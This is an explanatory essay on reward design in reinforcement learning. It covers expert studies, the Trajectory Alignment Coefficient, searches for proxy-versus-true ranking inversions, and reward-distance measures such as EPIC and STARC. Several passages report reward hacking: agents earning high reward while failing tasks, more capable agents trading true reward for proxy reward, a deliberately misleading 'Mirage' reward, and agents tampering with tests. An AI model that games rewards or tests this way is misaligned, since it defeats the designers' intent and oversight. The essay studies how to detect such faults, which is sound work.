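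Booth and colleagues measured how much the algorithm matters in a simple game. The agent moves around a small grid and tries to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

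Some of those changes in ranking could be noise among reward functions that work about equally well, but the largest differences were real. Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on one reward function. The agents avoided hunger for an average of 5,000 to 20,000 time steps per training run with the higher discount factor, and 87,000 to 102,000 with the lower one. Rankings of 107 reward functions also differed widely across four training algorithms, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

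Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could in this game. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the expert's final reward function did worse at the task than the best available policy in at least one layout of the grid. Most experts had judged each situation by itself and forgotten that rewards add up over time. One gave a seemingly modest 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent could earn the most by standing at the water and drinking forever.

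Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts overfitted their reward to an algorithm. Their test was loose, because an expert counted as overfitting if any of their earlier attempts clearly beat their final choice under any one of three algorithms. The study also covered only one game, with a known measure of success. The 53 per cent is more worrying, since it concerns the best policy under each reward function, regardless of which algorithm finds it.

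Language models can now run the same loop automatically, but the problem remains. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions from two such systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks that require dexterous handling of objects. Agents earned high rewards while failing the task with 10.4 per cent of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7 per cent of URDP's. The paper proposes a competing method, so independent figures would be useful.

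Watching agents is still useful for finding pairs of trajectories to check. If an agent does something odd, the designer can compare the trajectory's total reward with that of the same trajectory without the odd behaviour. Knox and colleagues also see nothing wrong with changing a reward when an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task should be.

### Scoring agreement over many comparisons

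A designer with many human judgements can combine them into one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer ranks them again by expected reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

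P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient, Kendall's tau-b, is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal. It is a standard statistic and doesn't require anyone to write down the true reward.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected reward of 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Most people would probably rank it below the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts all reversals equally, so it is fairly high even though this one favours a car that crashes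 on one trip in ten.

The coefficient also depends on which results people rank. Suppose someone ranks (6, 6), (10, 1), (5, 5) and (9, 0) by their averages, in that order. The sum of squares puts three of the six pairs in the same order and reverses the other three, so the coefficient is 0. If the person instead ranks (7, 7), (6, 6), (5, 5) and (4, 4), the coefficient is 1. A designer testing a curved rule therefore needs to include uneven results. Muslimani and colleagues also recommend a varied set of trajectories. In the hunger game, they found that coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200.

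In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for that game. Each practitioner worked under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
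| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also worked faster on average with the coefficient, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the measured times excluded the time needed to produce a ranking. More importantly, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, which also determined which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that practitioners choose better when they have a summary of a correct ranking, but not that real human judgements would have produced a correct ranking.

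In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They could see 15 of the 148 pairs of video clips that one of the researchers had compared by eye, along with the total reward for each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

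Neither experiment asked participants to judge a curved aggregation rule, so it remains untested whether the coefficient helps people notice one that favours uneven results. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed the lander's weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In three simulated tasks, these models did at least as well as those trained with the usual method of learning from preferences.

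## Can the search for inversions be automated?

If the designer can write the true reward as a formula, a program can search for pairs of results that the aggregation rule puts in the wrong order. It can do this before training begins, and it can compare far more results than people can rank. The search procedure below combines ideas from the literature but is not itself a published method. The figures are illustrative calculations unless credited to a source.

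### A search procedure

1. List every possible result set, or draw a sample if there are too many.
2. Calculate each set's true score and its proxy score.
3. Collect every pair in which one set has the higher proxy score and the other has the higher true score.
4. For each of these pairs, calculate the true loss, which is how much true score the agent gives up by choosing the set with the higher proxy score.
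5. Report the number of inversions and the pair with the largest loss.

Suppose each of two tasks has a whole-number outcome from 0 to 10. The true score is the average of the two outcomes, and the proxy is the sum of their squares. Both scores ignore the order of the tasks, so (10, 0) and (0, 10) count as one result set. That leaves 66 result sets, which form 2,145 pairs, and 85 of those pairs (about 4 per cent) are inversions.

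| Loss in the average | Number of inversions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52 | (10, 1) scores 101, (6, 6) scores 72 |
| 1 | 23 | (10, 0) scores 100, (6, 6) scores 72 |
| 1.5 | 9 | (10, 1) scores 101, (7, 7) scores 98 |
| 2 | 1 | (10, 0) scores 100, (7, 7) scores 98 |

The worst pair is (10, 0) and (7, 7), with averages of 5 and 7, a loss of 2. If outcomes could take any value, the loss could approach 2.07, so a search over whole numbers comes close to the true worst case.

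The same search gives a worst loss of 2 points for the sum of square roots, 3 for a bonus on each outcome of 8 or more, and 4 for both the maximum and the minimum.

Comparing every pair becomes slow as the number of tasks grows. Ten tasks with the same scale have 184,756 result sets and about 17 billion pairs. A program can find the worst pair much faster by sorting the sets from the lowest proxy score to the highest. As it goes through the list, it keeps track of the best true score among the sets with lower proxy scores. Subtracting the current set's true score from that best score gives the most true score the agent could lose by choosing the current set.

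With 100 tasks there are about 47 trillion result sets, so the designer has to sample, and random sampling works badly. If each outcome is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, nearly all sampled sets average between 4 and 6. The most harmful sets under squares average only about 2.5, so random sampling will almost certainly miss them. The program should therefore deliberately include very uneven sets, then change outcomes a little at a time to look for larger losses.

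*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) applies a similar idea to learned reward functions. Its method generates imaginary behaviour that the reward function scores highly, which exposes mistakes before an agent can exploit them. In a two-dimensional navigation task, reward functions trained by the comparison methods wrongly rewarded continuing past the goal. The new method greatly reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward function misclassified as good.

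### Targeted tests

A few simple tests can reveal common faults even when a full search is impractical. Each test makes a particular change to the outcomes and checks the effect on the rule's output.

| Test | Example | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the outcomes but keep their average | Under squares, (5, 5), (7, 3) and (10, 0) score 50, 58 and 100 | A curve that favours uneven or even results |
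| Improve one task alone | The maximum is 10 for both (10, 1) and (10, 9) | Progress that earns nothing or lowers the score |
| Use zero and negative outcomes | Under a product, (10, 0) scores the same as (0, 0) | Zeros that erase other results, or minus signs that cancel |
| Shift or rescale the outcomes | Adding 5 to the second task reverses the order of (10, 1) and (6, 6) under squares | A ranking that depends on an arbitrary zero or unit |
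| Duplicate a task | Counting the first task twice gives (10, 10, 1) an average of 7 and (6, 6, 6) an average of 6 | Hidden weights from overlapping tasks |

Several of these tests correspond to conditions that economists use to classify measures of social welfare. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists the Pigou-Dalton principle, which requires the score to rise when a well-off person gives some benefit to a worse-off one. A designer who cares only about the average should want no change in the score. Repeating the test with low, medium and high outcomes helps because an S-shaped function rewards uneven results in one range and even results in another. Small transfers can also miss a jump. With a bonus at 8, the sets (5, 5), (6, 4) and (7, 3) all score 0, but (8, 2) scores 1.

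Testing zeros matters because programmers often add a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and the size of that constant changes how much the agent should sacrifice to avoid a zero. If the constant is 0.001, a sum of logarithms treats the pair (10, 0) as equal to about (0.1, 0.1). If the constant is 1, it treats the same pair as equal to about (2.3, 2.3).

The shift test adds different constants to different tasks' rewards and checks whether the ranking changes. Under the sum of squares, (10, 1) beats (6, 6), but adding 5 to the second task reverses the order, with 136 for (10, 6) and 157 for (6, 11). According to *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), among rules that meet a few standard conditions such as the Pigou-Dalton principle, the plain sum is essentially the only one that always keeps its ranking under such shifts. A curved rule that fails the test isn't necessarily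 wrong, but its designer needs a reason for where each task's zero lies.

Rescaling matters for exponential rules. Dividing every outcome by 100, for example, is enough to move (6, 6) ahead of (10, 1).

The plain average also fails the duplication test, since copying one task doubles its weight. This failure is useful if two supposedly different tasks measure nearly the same skill. Copying every task instead tests whether the rule can compare lists of different lengths. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) argues that averages are more meaningful than sums for comparing different populations. Under a sum, six tasks at 5 points each beat two tasks at 10. Under a product, an agent that scores 0.9 on every task gets 0.81 for two tasks and 0.12 for twenty.

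### Which results can the agent reach?

A search over every conceivable result set can report inversions that do no harm. For example, if the agent can reach (8, 8), it earns 128 under squares and has no reason to choose (10, 0), which earns 100. But if (7, 7) is the best even result it can reach, the inversion matters, because (7, 7) earns only 98.

The search is therefore worth running again on the results the agent can plausibly reach. Among these, the designer should also compare the result with the highest proxy score to the one with the highest true score. The difference in their true scores is the loss if training succeeds completely, while the worst pair found by the search shows how bad a single wrong choice could be during training.

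The set of attainable results changes as agents improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the size of the agent's model, its training time, how finely it could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Sometimes the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. A search based on what an earlier agent could do may therefore miss the results that a stronger agent finds.

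### Checking every policy in a small environment

In a very small environment, a program can check every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. It calculates each policy's expected return under the true reward and the proxy, then runs the search procedure on policies instead of result sets. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million such policies, which is manageable, but with 20 states there are about a trillion.

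Skalse and colleagues released software for a broader search alongside their definition of hackable pairs. Given an environment and a list of policies, it finds every ranking of those policies that some reward function could produce. For a chosen ranking, it also finds the reward functions that tie some differently ranked policies without reversing the order of any pair.

Their example has two states, and the agent chooses at each step which state to be in next. The four policies are always going to the first state, always going to the second, staying put and switching every time. Four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but the software finds only 12 that a reward function can produce, because the four returns are linked. With the example's discount factor of 0.5 and a random starting state, the average return of the two "always go" policies equals three-quarters of the return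 from staying plus one-quarter of the return from switching, so no reward function can rank both "always go" policies above both of the others. A designer who tested imaginary rankings instead of real policies might worry about conflicts that can't occur.

The method has limits even in small environments. The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of policies, reaching 3.6 million for ten. If the search finds no inversions, that result applies only to the policies on the list, not to an agent that can choose at random.

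### EPIC

Most environments are too large for such a check, so researchers have looked for a single number that shows how much two reward functions differ. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which they believed was the first method to measure this difference without training an agent.

The first step removes differences that don't affect the best policy. Suppose a robot earns a point for each metre it moves towards a door and loses a point for each metre it moves away. These points add up to the same total on every route from the same starting point to the door, so they don't change which route is best. The general form, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a value and γ is the discount factor.

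EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. If the original reward includes shaping, the extra terms cancel it. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The distance is

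√((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.7 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, which is the true return lost by following the proxy's best policy instead of the true reward's best policy. The regret is at most

16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is larger if the chosen transitions poorly represent what the two policies do. The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose every reward is either 1 or −1. Two policies can then differ in return by at most 2/(1 − γ), so the bound says something new only if the distance is below 1/(8K). K is never less than 1, so distances above 0.125 come with no useful guarantee.

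EPIC can still reveal faults that you would miss by watching an agent. In one small grid, two reward functions have the same best policy if every move works as intended, but only one penalises falling off a cliff. If the agent can slip, their best policies differ. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

In another experiment, Gleave and colleagues compared learned reward functions in a simulated maze. Two of the functions had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on them earned average true returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of −27 and −31.

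They also designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat such comparisons. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, which gives more reward than the real one. An agent trained on it scored −30. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with transitions from random actions and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, because neither kind of behaviour often led near the false goal. Mixing the two raised the distance to 0.40. A search over result sets has the same weakness if it never includes uneven ones.

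### STARC and later work

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, a variant that uses knowledge of how the environment behaves to avoid judging a learned reward far outside its training data. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) then defined a family of distances with stronger guarantees than either method.

A STARC distance ignores potential shaping and changes that leave an action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for reaching one and 0 for reaching the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each. STARC then rescales both reward functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies identically, whereas EPIC can give such functions a positive distance.

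Suppose the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

U × distance × (best true return − worst true return)

There is also always such a pair with a loss of at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants that don't depend on which two reward functions the designer compares. A small STARC distance therefore means that no wrongly ranked pair has a very large loss, and a large distance means that some pair does. The search procedure gives similar information, but it also identifies the pair and gives its loss in points.

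Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for a standard STARC distance, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC was less precise for a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. A reward function equivalent to the true one should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order was right, but nobody could have told from the 0.90 alone that the equivalent reward was harmless.

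*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Another reason for caution is that EPIC distance didn't predict performance in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), which measured the distance between reference rewards and the rewards produced by automated methods such as Eureka. On two collections of simulated robot tasks, the overall correlations between this distance and the benchmark score were −0.08 and +0.08.

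This result doesn't refute the theory. The distances used only transitions from a competent policy, the kind of narrow sample that hid the fault in Mirage. Training also stopped early based on the benchmark score, so a reward could look good even if further training on it would have done harm. But the result suggests that designers shouldn't choose between reasonable reward functions by EPIC distance alone.

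### Rules that use episode totals

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare rewards for single transitions. They work for rules applied to each step (RSR), but they work for rules applied to episode totals (ESR) only if the state includes the running totals.

If the agent's reward at each step is the rule's value for the new totals minus its value for the old ones, and there is no discounting, the reward has exactly the form of potential shaping. EPIC's first step then removes all of it and leaves nothing to compare. The usual argument that shaping is harmless fails here because episodes end with different totals. Giving the agent the entire score on the last step avoids the problem.

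Comparing whole episodes is simpler. Gleave and colleagues used one such measure, Episode Return Correlation, as a baseline for EPIC. This baseline correlates the total rewards that two functions give to the same episodes, then converts the correlation to a distance with the formula EPIC uses. Its results depended heavily on the choice of episodes in their tests, and it gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56 when starting positions varied.

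*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares rankings of trajectories, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, because training agents in its environments was too resource-intensive. It argues that the coefficient also has the advantage of measuring how a reward ranks all trajectories, not just the best ones.

Measures of overall agreement can hide a bad worst case. For the 66 result sets in the worked example, the coefficient between the average and the sum of squares is about 0.90. If the two outcomes vary independently and every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the correlation between the two scores is 0.96, which gives a distance of only 0.14. Yet the sum of squares still ranks (10, 0) above (7, 7).

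None of the transition-based distances covers a nonlinear rule applied to long-run averages (SER), because ordinary rewards can't express most such rules, as Skalse and Abate showed. The search procedure still works if each list contains a policy's expected outcomes instead of the outcomes of one episode.

### What automated tests miss

The search can find inversions only between listed results. Gleave and colleagues make the same point about every method that treats a reward function as a black box, including training an agent and watching it. If a designer tests only outcomes from 0 to 10 and a bug later produces −20, squaring will give the agent 400 points.

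An automated search also relies on the designer stating the true reward correctly. If the designer writes down the average but would be unhappy with (10, 0), the search will find no inversions in a plain sum, so the sum will pass. The search relies on accurate outcomes too, so it can't detect an agent that earns a 10 by tampering with a test.

Finally, the reward code may not contain the function that training actually maximises. The code for a language model's pass/fail reward computes a plain average, so a search of it would find no inversions. But if the training algorithm is GRPO with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the objective a nonlinear function of each question's success rate. A search of that objective, with success rates on two questions varied in steps of 0.1, finds inversions that lower the average success rate by up to 10 percentage points. For example,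 the objective ranks rates of 1.0 and 0.2, which average 0.6, above 0.7 and 0.7. The designer therefore has to include in the search every later step that changes the reward, such as clipping or normalisation, and use the same group size as in training.
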